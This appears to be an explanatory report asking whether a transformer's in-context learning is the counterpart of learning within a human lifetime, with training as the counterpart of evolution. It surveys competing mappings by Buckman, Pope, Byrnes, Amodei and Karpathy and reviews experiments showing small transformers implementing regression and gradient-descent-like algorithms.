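# In-context learning in transformers as the counterpart of learning within a human lifetime

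## What changes when a transformer learns, and what changes when a person does

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the text it is processing, without any change to the model itself. ChatGPT or Claude, for example, can read a few examples of an unfamiliar task and then do the task. The model's general abilities come from the slower process of training, in which computers adjust billions of stored numbers using a very large body of text. Two views compare these processes with learning in living things. The context-as-lifetime view compares training to evolution, and in-context learning to the learning a person does in a lifetime. The training-as-lifetime view compares training to a lifetime of learning instead.

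### Weights, activations and attention

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. Each run uses two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights are set during training and stay the same whatever the text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion of them. The activations are temporary values that the network computes from the text, layer by layer, so they change when the text does.

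What the network computes at one position can depend on earlier positions because of an operation called attention. In each layer the network multiplies the activations at every position by three matrices of weights, which yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the value as the content that a token contributes, while the query and the keys settle how much of each token's content to use. The network takes the query at the current position and multiplies it with the key at that position and at each earlier one, which gives a similarity score for each. It scales the scores and passes them through a function called softmax, which turns them into proportions that add up to one. Then it averages the values in those proportions. In symbols, with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values and $d$ for the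 length of a key, the result is

$$\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A transformer computes each key from both weights and activations. In the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), the key at position $t$ is $k_t = W_K h_t$, where $h_t$ is the activations at that position and $W_K$ is a matrix of weights. A new text changes $h_t$, and therefore the keys, but not $W_K$.

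Processing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows by one entry per layer with each token. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts its size at about 42 gigabytes for a single text of 128,000 tokens in Llama-3-70B. The model's roughly 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the cache for one long text is nearly a third the size of the model.

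The context is all the text a model can draw on at one moment, including instructions, conversation, documents and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the limit on its length. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its models, Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens, almost five hundred times as long. Accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up, according to the same page.

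Training sets the network's weights by repeating a step called gradient descent. The network starts from random weights and processes a stretch of text. The training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining repeats this step over a huge, general collection of text (300 billion tokens for GPT-3). In post-training, developers adjust the weights further with smaller, more selective material, such as examples of good answers to users' requests, and with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when people or automatic graders score them well. In-weight learning is any change in behaviour that comes from updating the weights at either stage.

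### What a prompt does, and what remains afterwards

Suppose that someone gives a trained model these four lines and lets it continue:

> drosp → drospelo
> quemp → quempelo
> veltch → veltchelo
> glinth →

A capable model will very probably write "glinthelo". The words are all invented, so it is unlikely that any document in the training text contained the answer. Training gave the model a general ability to continue patterns, but this particular pattern came from the prompt. The first three lines left keys and values in every layer, and at the last arrow attention mixed those values into the computation, which raised the probability of a word with the same ending. Without those lines, the model would continue "glinth" some other way, even though no gradient descent had changed its weights.

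When the conversation ends, every weight has the same value it had at the start. The next conversation begins without the stored keys and values of the last one, so a model that handled the invented ending without error will need the examples again. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, describes two ways to carry text forward. In compaction, the application asks the model to summarise a conversation that is about to exceed the window, and the summary replaces the conversation, sometimes with a loss of detail. In what the tutorial calls written memory, the model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next, so a preference a user mentioned on Tuesday is already in the context on Thursday. In both cases, the text is stored outside the network and the model has to process it again. A developer might also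 train a later model on saved conversations, but that would be in-weight learning.

### The inner loop of meta-learning

The name "in-context learning" comes from Brown and colleagues, who were reacting to fine-tuning, the usual way in 2020 to make a language model do a new task. Fine-tuning updates the weights on a dataset made for that task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues observed that people mostly manage with a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations, so they tested GPT-3 without updating its weights. They gave it an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), one demonstration ("one-shot"), or as many demonstrations as the context window would hold, usually between 10 and 100 ("few-shot").

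On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several, which was better than fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On Natural Questions, another set, demonstrations raised its score from 14.6% to 29.9%, but a fine-tuned model scored 36.6%. These gains could come as much from clarifying the format as from learning. Artificial puzzles are better evidence of learning. With 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 38.6% of puzzles that required restoring a word whose letters had been rotated. With one example, its scores on puzzles of this general kind fell by half or more, and with none it could rarely solve them. The researchers also gave it definitions of made-up words, including "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, and asked it to use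 each in a sentence. All five sentences were at least plausible, but the test was small and informal.

Brown and colleagues described their findings using a scheme from meta-learning, which is training on many tasks so that the trained system can learn a new one quickly. In this scheme, a slow outer loop shapes a learner, which then does its own learning in a fast inner loop. For GPT-3, the outer loop was pretraining. Nobody had divided the training text into tasks, but ordinary documents contain many small repeated ones, such as a page of sums or a glossary, and a network that picks up the pattern from the first few items will predict the rest better. The inner loop was whatever happened inside the network as it processed a single sequence, and they called this loop "in-context learning". The term applied whether the model learned a task from the prompt or recognised one from its training,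 and they left open which it did. They guessed that the answer differs by task, since nobody could learn to translate French from a few lines, whereas the meaning of a nonsense word has to come from the prompt.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how people and neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that the inner loop may have a different learning rate and updating procedure from the outer one, and may be biased towards different generalisations. This matters when comparing transformers with people. Pretraining by gradient descent takes hundreds of billions of tokens, but this doesn't show that learning within a context is also slow or wasteful. Good learning within a context also doesn't show that gradient descent would generalise as well from the same material.

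Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, distinguish a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. The narrow sense covers prompts that list pairs of inputs and outputs and end with a new input, such as English greetings with their French equivalents, or the invented words above. Most theoretical work has dealt with prompts of this form. In the broad sense, in-context learning occurs wherever earlier material improves later predictions. Their criterion compares two ideal predictors, one with access to everything so far in the sequence and the other with access only to the current item and its position. If the first does better on average, then training on such sequences should produce in-context learning of some kind.

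Many things pass this test, including instructions, explanations attached to examples, and role prompts. In one cited experiment, a line introducing a "masterful French translator" produced better translations than a simple list of examples. Even interpreting a pronoun passes, because a model has to combine information from several parts of the sentence to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big".

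Lampinen and colleagues themselves raise the worry that a term this broad may be empty. They answer that a model which reads a truly new definition and then uses it correctly has surely learned something, and that keeping track of new characters and objects in a story is only a small step further. This argument is persuasive for definitions and stories, but less so for subject-verb agreement, which they count as a minimal case. They also grant that passing the test is little evidence of how far the learning will generalise, since even very crude statistical models of word sequences adapt to context in a limited way.

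From here on, this report uses "in-context learning" in the broad sense. The narrow sense would leave out most of the material that could affect a model's values, because instructions, character descriptions and records of long conversations seldom take the form of paired examples. The "improvement" in the definition means better prediction of text, which does not always mean better answers. For example, a page of wrong sums makes a model more likely to produce another wrong sum, and this also counts as in-context learning.

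### Genome, development, synapses and working memory

A person starts with a genome, the DNA that parents pass on. In a very simple animal, the genome could in principle list every connection in the nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and *A critique of pure learning* notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The human genome is too small for such a list. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate its capacity at around $10^9$ bits, whereas a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least $10^{15}$. These figures are rough, but a gap of five or six orders of magnitude leaves little doubt that the genome holds rules for wiring rather than a full list of connections.

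Development turns the rules into a brain. *Constructive connectomics* treats it as a kind of decompression, in which dividing cells form a family tree, different genes are active in different branches, and growing nerve fibres follow the resulting gradients to their targets. Shuvaev and colleagues tested the general idea on artificial networks by having a small network generate the weights of one 322 times its size, built to read handwritten digits. The large network was right 94% of the time before any further training, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after ordinary training. The researchers alternated between training the large network and fitting the small one to it, which they describe as an inner loop of learning within an outer loop of evolution. Their inner loop changes weights and GPT-3's does not, so the term "inner loop" tells us only that one process runs inside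 another, not whether it leaves the weights alone.

Experience keeps changing the brain's synapses after the brain has formed. Neuroscientists have most studied long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after activity, which two papers described in rabbits in 1973. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can last at least a year in rats. An opposite process, long-term depression, weakens synapses. Some of the evidence linking such changes to learning comes from an experiment in which mice practised balancing on a rotating rod. Connections between the cells that had been active in two motor areas became denser, but only in the mice that mastered the rod. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about which side of the synapse changes, but that dispute does not undermine the link with memory. *Synaptic Plasticity and the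 Neurobiology of Learning and Memory* (Panuccio, Petrosini and Berretta, 2026) calls synaptic plasticity the principal cellular basis of learning and memory. So when a person learns a word and still knows it next month, the connections in their brain have, as far as anyone can tell, physically changed, whereas a transformer picks up a word from its context without any change to its weights.

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person has actively in mind, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, gives its capacity as about four chunks (groups of items bound together by meaning) and its duration as about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. It appears to depend at least partly on continuing activity in the prefrontal cortex and connected areas. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites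 experiments in which people made more errors on trials where this activity was weaker, though there are still competing models of how the activity sustains itself. Anthropic applies the same term, in quotation marks, to the context window. Both hold material for current use, but they differ in size and in their connection to long-term storage. A person can move information from working memory into long-term memory, which rests on lasting changes in synaptic strength, whereas a standard transformer has no process that moves anything from its stored keys and values into its weights.

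## The claim that a context is a lifetime and training is evolution

People often compare training a language model with educating a child, and then find training strangely wasteful. Supporters of the context-as-lifetime view think this is the wrong comparison. They hold that the finished weights are like a genome, and that the model's life begins when it starts to read a context. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

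1. Training is a slow outer loop which, like evolution, shapes a learner.
2. The trained model runs a real learning process while it reads, although its weights stay fixed.
3. That process does for the model what a lifetime of learning does for a person.
4. Therefore what a person acquires in life, including values, has its counterpart in the context.

The first premise requires training to be slow, which it is, and also to produce a learner rather than a network that has only stored many answers. Researchers test the second requirement by varying the training data and checking whether in-context learning appears. If it appears only with certain kinds of data, then training produces learners, as evolution does, only under those conditions.

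The word "real" in the second premise excludes a model that uses a prompt only to recognise a task it already learned in training. Brown and colleagues left open the possibility that GPT-3 does only this. In small transformers, researchers can try to work out which algorithm the network runs as it reads. With full-sized language models, they can alter the examples in the prompt, for instance by attaching wrong answers, and see whether the model follows the examples or falls back on what it learned in training.

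The third premise is the most demanding, since a lifetime of learning includes skills that take years of practice. A model could learn a word ending from three examples but be unable to learn a trade from its context. The relevant evidence concerns how the context compares with human memory, whether people and models generalise in the same way from the same material, and whether a model can acquire a large, unfamiliar skill with its weights fixed.

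The conclusion about values needs a further assumption, because people may inherit some of what they care about. Aversion to pain, for example, may come mostly from the genome, even though a child learns geography from experience. In the analogy, the counterparts of inherited concerns would be in the model's weights. Researchers can look for the division between weights and context by trying to change a model's expressed values (the preferences shown in its words and choices) through context alone, and comparing the result with the effect of further training.

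### The argument from data, and a retraction

Much of the view's appeal comes from how much text training requires. In *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* (2022), Amitay responded to a friend's remark that children learn language from far less data than ChatGPT did by saying that the friend had confused ChatGPT with the algorithm that produced it. On this account, children need little data because their ancestors' experience has already shaped the human brain, so the training loop should be compared with evolution. Amitay compared the weights to DNA and, more tentatively, the network's architecture to the development that turns DNA into a grown person. Amitay would therefore judge ChatGPT's own learning by how it uses information from earlier in a conversation, which is its equivalent of earlier in life.

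Amitay concluded that if the weights are a genome, ChatGPT knows that Abraham Lincoln was a US president only in the way that a child knows to pull a hand away from a hot oven. In the ordinary human sense, it would know only what a user has told it. This is hard to accept, because a model can explain who Lincoln was and reason about his presidency, which is quite unlike a reflex.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman drew the same analogy in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, starting from a longer list of differences between neural networks and people. Networks have separate phases for training and use, whereas people learn as they go. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Like Brown and colleagues, Buckman noted that fine-tuning takes far more examples than a person needs. Training a network on one skill can also ruin another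 (catastrophic forgetting), while human skills fade slowly. Buckman argued that these differences make sense if gradient descent is the counterpart of evolution, which is also slow and resource-intensive. In-context learning is then the counterpart of human learning, since it too is quick and works on a stream of experience.

He also offered a mathematical link. Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ by

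$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. According to Buckman, a handful of assumptions about evolution give a similar result: the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Even so, this does little to favour his mapping. Many processes improve something by small local steps, and a brain that adjusted its synapses to reduce its errors would be another. The equation leaves open whether $w$ is more like a genome or more like a set of synapses.

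Buckman claimed only that this was the best framing he had found, and he expected a better one to replace it. He gave two counterexamples. Large language models have more weights than human DNA has room for, and a model at its "birth", the start of a session, is far more capable than a newborn baby. He suggested that developers may be putting more information into weights than biology has put into DNA. The second counterexample is more damaging to the third premise. A model that can already write essays and software has less left to learn, so much of what it does in a context may depend little on the context.

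In 2023 a reader put a more cautious version of the claim to Quintin Pope, who rejects the comparison with evolution. Pope researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals and values their developers intend. The reader thought that training resembled a history of many lifetimes, which matter now only because they shaped how the model interprets its input, and that the present context resembled the current lifetime. The reader granted that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and also found the comparison awkward because people learn a great deal by prediction during their lives, while a language model does most of that learning in training, its supposed evolutionary past. Facts about the world therefore end up in the same weights as whatever corresponds to a person's inborn drives.

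Amitay later withdrew most of the 2022 post. A commenter had objected, among other things, that a lifetime of experience puts far more information into synapses than a genome could hold. Amitay was largely convinced and added a list of mistakes to the post. Amitay had accepted the received idea that a child's surroundings contain too little data for learning a language, without a compelling reason to trust it. Children also take in much more than words, such as the sight and feel of the things people are talking about. Amitay had mentioned this only in a footnote, but came to see it as a very good objection to everything else in the post. The post had also oversimplified human learning, which involves several kinds of memory, something like reinforcement learning, and skills for learning that people acquire over time.

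These reasons count against the argument from data more than against the analogy itself. If children receive much more information than a word count suggests, the gap between a child's data and a model's pretraining data shrinks, and there is less to explain by evolution. None of them shows that a model fails to learn from its context. Amitay still thought it useful to compare machine learning with human intelligence, but mostly to understand how they differ.

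### Mappings that put the lifetime in the weights

Pope sees training as the counterpart of learning within a lifetime because of what each process changes. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's output, much as experience changes the synapses that produce a person's thoughts. Evolution changes genes, which affect a person's thoughts only indirectly, through the brain and the ways of learning they help to build.

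Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes evolution as a cycle. The animals in each generation go through many billions of steps of learning, then die, and what they learned is lost. Differences in reproductive success then slightly shift the balance of traits in the species. Gradient descent has no comparable loss, since each update builds on the weights from the previous one.

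Training does resemble evolution in one way. A network may learn within a single stretch of training text, in the inner loop that Brown and colleagues described, but only a slight shift in the weights remains afterwards. Each stretch is therefore like a short life that has a small effect on later ones. However, gradient descent computes how each weight affected the predictions, whereas natural selection depends on little beyond which animals left offspring.

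Pope disagreed with the context-as-lifetime view most bluntly in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that current AI does not get smarter as it runs, whereas people get smarter over their lives. Pope first took this as a claim about training and objected that models plainly improve during training. Yudkowsky explained that he meant GPT-4 in use, after training. Pope replied that a person's lifelong learning and a single run of a trained model are "completely different things" (*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, 2023).

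He argued that developers choose to separate learning from use. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, updated its weights only after finished games, but DeepMind could have updated them during play. OpenAI could likewise train GPT-4 on a conversation as it happened, though this would cost more and would let malicious users corrupt the model. On this view, continuous learning over a lifetime would differ from ordinary training only in when the weights are updated.

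But Pope conceded in a footnote that in-context learning arguably counts as getting smarter while running. With fixed weights, a model can apply instructions to new cases, write a plan and do better by following it, and learn to classify images. Given this concession, "completely different" is too strong. The remaining dispute is about how much a model can learn this way, and whether that is enough to stand in for a lifetime of learning.

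Pope also cited experiments that trained language models on the same small set of task data after different amounts of pretraining. The models with more pretraining generalised more broadly, while those with less relied on shallow rules and memorisation. So pretraining can improve later learning in the weights as well as in context. This supports the idea that training shapes a learner, but the later learning in these experiments happened in the weights.

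Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argues that engineers do for AI what evolution did for humans. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the code for training and running a model, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thought and behaviour to the trained model. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He thinks evolution's counterpart, if it has one, is a search over architectures, reward functions and the settings of a learning algorithm.

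Such a search is different from pretraining. Suppose engineers replace a network whose units connect to every unit in the next layer with one that applies the same small filter across a whole picture. The two networks will learn different things from the same pictures, but both start with random weights, and neither can recognise anything until someone trains it.

Byrnes expected people to go on designing learning algorithms themselves, because these algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles. Automatic search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Byrnes admitted that GPT-3 is an awkward case for this argument. Gradient descent found its weights, and the trained model does learn in a sense, by working things out in earlier layers and applying them in later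 ones.

He doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI, and in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) he also doubted that it would be enough for learning on the job. His earlier essay used GPT-3 as its main example, so its low estimate of in-context learning needs checking against newer models.

Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) uses nearly the same mapping, with AI companies in the role of evolution. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its synapses to predict better. Pretraining does something very similar with tokens. If the theory is right, this is a good reason to compare pretraining with learning in a lifetime, though Alexander calls the match close but not exact.

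### Amodei's scale and Karpathy's two comparisons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the learning phases of a language model fall between the human ones. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he pointed out that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more words than a person sees, but said that trained models learn very well within a context of a million tokens.

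Amodei put human adaptation on a scale that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He suggested that pretraining and reinforcement learning lie between evolution and human learning, because a network starts from random weights while a brain starts with its regions already connected to inputs and outputs. He also suggested that in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term human learning, but said he didn't know the full answer.

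Patel asked why companies build special training environments to teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack, if models learn so well from a context. Amodei answered that Anthropic wanted broad generalisation, as in pretraining, and was not trying to cover every skill. This fits his scale, but it leaves open how much a model could learn from a context without training on similar work.

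In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described pretraining to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* as "crappy evolution", a practical way to produce a system with enough built in for further learning to start. His example of what evolution builds in was the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. But in the same conversation he compared the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. This second comparison places pretraining within a lifetime, because people don't inherit memories of what their ancestors read.

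Patel's position was close to the context-as-lifetime view. He suggested that gradient descent gives rise to in-context learning much as evolution gives rise to human learning, and that the new process then works in its own way. But he also saw a difficulty with calling pretraining "crappy evolution", because evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself.

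Karpathy accepted the objection and said that pretraining produces both a store of facts and circuits for such things as in-context learning. He would like researchers to strip out much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he called a "cognitive core". If they succeeded, the remaining weights would resemble a genome more closely than the weights of present models do.

The table sets these mappings side by side. A dash means that the person assigns no clear counterpart.

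| | Buckman and Amitay | Pope | Byrnes | Amodei | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Genome** | Weights | Learning algorithm and reward function | Code for training and running the model | No exact counterpart | Pretrained weights, as a starting point |
| **Synapses** | What the model builds up from its context | Weights | Weights | Partly weights, partly context | Weights, as hazy memory |
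| **Working memory** | — | — | — | Context, in part | Context |
| **Weights** | Genome | Synapses | Synapses | Between what evolution gives and what a person learns | Inherited ability and hazy long-term memory |
| **Context** | Experience of a lifetime | A single run of a trained mind, with some learning | — | Between long-term and short-term learning | Working memory |

### Evidence that could favour one mapping

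Each of these mappings rests on a real similarity, so finding more similarities will not settle which is best. An analogy is useful for what it lets people infer about things they haven't yet observed, and these mappings lead to different expectations.

If the context is the counterpart of a lifetime, the enormous amount of data used in pretraining is little evidence of how quickly the trained model can learn. A fair test would give a person and a model the same material, with no further training for the model. The material would have to be unfamiliar to both, or researchers could mistake recall for fast learning. The context-as-lifetime view would gain support if the model learned about as much as the person from a similar amount of material. It would lose support if the model succeeded only when its training text had contained something similar, because the weights would then be supplying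 what a person gets from experience.

Human learning also accumulates, with later skills building on earlier ones. A model that kept improving over a very long context, as a person does over months of practice, would fit the idea of a lifetime. If the improvement stopped after the first few examples, Karpathy's comparison with working memory would fit better. Amodei's scale is harder to test, since almost any result would fall somewhere between his marks. Testing it would require saying how far along the scale in-context learning lies, for instance which kinds of skill a model should be able to learn from a million tokens and which should need training.

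Testing the claim for values requires a different experiment, in which developers train two models to have different priorities and then give both the same long context. If the two end up with similar priorities, the context has had much of the influence that the context-as-lifetime view attributes to it. If each keeps its earlier priorities, the training-as-lifetime view is more plausible, and developers who care about alignment have more reason to concentrate on training. Byrnes's mapping suggests also comparing models whose training differs only in the reward function. The results for values need not match those for skills. A model might learn an unfamiliar game from its context much as a person would, but keep the priorities it got from training.

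## Learning algorithms inside small transformers

The context-as-lifetime view holds only if a trained model can learn while its weights stay fixed. This is hard to show in a full-sized language model, because its training text is too large for anyone to rule out that it contained the task. In 2022 and 2023, several groups avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented numerical tasks instead of text. They knew which tasks each network had been trained on, and they could compare its answers with those of standard statistical methods.

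### What counts as implementing a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns a rule for new cases. Least squares, for instance, takes pairs of numbers and returns the line with the smallest total squared error. According to *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), in-context learning does the same thing when judged by its inputs and outputs, and least squares would itself count as an in-context learner. But mathematicians worked out least squares, while a transformer acquires its procedure through training on many prompts.

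Let $D$ be the examples in a prompt, $x_q$ the new case (the query), and $A(D)$ the rule that an algorithm $A$ derives from the examples. A transformer $T$ with fixed weights $\theta$ implements $A$ if

$$T_\theta(D, x_q) = A(D)(x_q)$$

for every set of examples and every query. In experiments the two sides agree only approximately, and researchers can check only some of the possible prompts.

Two different procedures can give the same predictions, so a stricter sense of "implements" also requires the intermediate states to match. If the algorithm improves an estimate step by step, the activations in successive layers should contain the successive estimates.

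A mathematician can sometimes choose weights by hand that make a transformer run a given algorithm. This proves the architecture can do this, but training might still produce quite different weights.

### One layer of attention as one step of gradient descent

The best-known construction of this kind comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The simplest case is a model that predicts $y$ by multiplying a single number $x$ by a slope $w$. Given $N$ examples, the squared-error loss is

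$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the slope by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

If the slope starts at zero, $w x_i$ vanishes and the slope after one step is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is therefore

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i\, x_q$$

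Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax. It multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query is $x_q$, the total is $\sum_i y_i x_i x_q$, which is the gradient-descent prediction without the constant $\eta/N$. Another weight matrix in the layer can supply the constant. When each input is a list of numbers, the product $x_i x_q$ becomes a dot product and the argument is otherwise the same.

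Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The correct slope is 2. The sum is $2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3 = 30$. With $\eta = 0.4$ and two examples, the constant is 0.2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct. With $\eta = 0.2$, the constant is 0.1 and the prediction is 3, because a single step at this rate moves the slope only from 0 to 1.

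A second layer can take a second step. In the construction, each layer also subtracts its current prediction from the outputs stored with the examples, leaving only the errors. The first step, at $\eta = 0.2$, changes the stored outputs from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same formula to these and gets $0.1 \times (1 \times 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 \times 3) = 1.5$, which brings the total prediction to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would also predict 4.5 after two steps.

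The slope exists only implicitly, in the transformer's activations, and disappears with the prompt. The weights contain the procedure for learning it, including the learning rate. This division resembles the context-as-lifetime view's distinction between what an animal inherits and what it learns, although a single slope is very little to learn.

No built-in learning rate suits every prompt. If the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), the correct slope is still 2, but a single step with $\eta = 0.4$ gives a slope of 4 and a prediction of 12 for the same query. For a single layer of this kind, training can at best find a rate that works well on average.

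### Regression experiments with trained networks

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set up the experiment that most later work copied. It used a transformer built like GPT-2, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Each training prompt had its own hidden function, defined by 20 random coefficients. The prompt listed inputs of 20 random numbers each, paired with the function's outputs, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The network trained for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts per step, for a total of 32 million functions.

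Garg and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the network on new functions, scaling the error so that always answering zero would score 1. Least squares makes no error after 20 examples, because they are enough to determine the 20 coefficients exactly. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

The network must have worked out coefficients it had never seen, because it did better than it could have by storing its training functions and picking the closest one. Even the best of 32 million stored functions would have given an error of about 0.2. When the researchers trained a network on only 10,000 functions, the best stored one would have given an error of about 0.5, yet that network did nearly as well as the first.

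The network could also have copied the output of whichever example looked most like the query. To test this, the researchers gave all the example inputs the same pattern of plus and minus signs and gave the query a pattern that was almost always different. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, much less than copying from near neighbours would produce. When they added random noise to the outputs, which training had never included, the network's error showed the same odd bump near 20 examples as the error of least squares. This shared weakness is good evidence that the two methods are related.

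But the network had learned a procedure that works for inputs of roughly the size used in training, rather than exact least squares. Multiplying all the inputs by three raised its error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, although this change makes no difference to least squares.

The same recipe worked for other kinds of function, with a separate network for each:

- For functions with only three non-zero coefficients out of 20, the network's error after 10 examples was 0.09. The error of Lasso, a standard method that favours solutions with many zeros, was 0.08.
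- For small neural networks with 100 hidden units, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.17. Training a network of the same design on those examples by a form of gradient descent gave 0.17 as well.
- For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the error after 100 examples was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, scored 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers told it that only the sign of each input mattered.

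The result for decision trees is the most striking, but the network's advantage over XGBoost probably came partly from its training on millions of trees of the same depth and type as those in the test. XGBoost is a general tool and had no such preparation. An animal whose ancestors lived in a stable environment has a similar advantage, but it may do badly if the environment changes.

To find out which algorithm such networks resemble, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained a 16-layer transformer on functions with eight coefficients. With fewer than eight examples, many lists of coefficients fit perfectly, and different algorithms choose different ones. They compared the network's predictions with those of several algorithms, and used its predictions on many queries to work out the coefficients it was in effect using. By both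 measures, the network was closest to least squares, which picks the smallest coefficients that fit. A single step of gradient descent and a comparison with near neighbours matched less well.

The algorithm that best matched the network changed with the network's size and the noise in its training data, so transformers may not learn a single algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues could also recover the estimated coefficients from activations in the late layers. This bears on whether the network implements an algorithm in the stricter sense, but they call the evidence preliminary, and a network's activations can contain information that doesn't affect its answer.

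Von Oswald and colleagues had stronger evidence for a simpler network, because they could examine its weights directly. They trained a single layer of linear attention on functions with ten coefficients, giving it ten examples per prompt, and compared it with their hand-built layer on 10,000 new tasks. The two made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets produced a layer that performed equally well. Both layers got worse by the same amount on inputs larger than those in training. Together, these results are very strong evidence that training finds gradient descent in this one-layer network.

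Von Oswald and colleagues describe the trained network as a mesa-optimiser, a term from alignment research for an optimiser that arises inside a trained model. The term can suggest more than they found, because the layer optimises only its fit to the examples in the prompt, and does so in one step.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explained mathematically why training ends up there. They proved that when a single layer of linear attention has the lowest possible average loss on random regression tasks, it performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning means using a different step size in different directions. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and each prompt has $n$ examples, the best step size in that direction is

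$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With a large number of examples, the step size is close to $1/\lambda_i$, so the layer takes small steps in directions where the inputs vary a lot and large steps where they vary little. With few examples, the second term grows and makes every step smaller. For inputs with 20 directions of variance 1, the formula gives a step size of about 0.66 with 40 examples and 0.49 with 20. The layer's weights thus encode how much to rely on a small sample, and this information comes entirely from training. Ahn and colleagues cite a later proof that training the layer with gradient descent reaches this optimum.

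Their results for deeper networks are weaker. They find weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero, and show that a network with these weights carries out several preconditioned steps. Such weights need not minimize the loss, but in an experiment with three layers their loss was close to zero.

### The dispute over gradient descent

Plain gradient descent matches the behavior of deeper networks less closely. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, networks with two or more layers outperformed gradient descent run for one step per layer. A modified version called GD++ matched these networks almost perfectly. Between steps, GD++ shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so a single learning rate suits all directions better.

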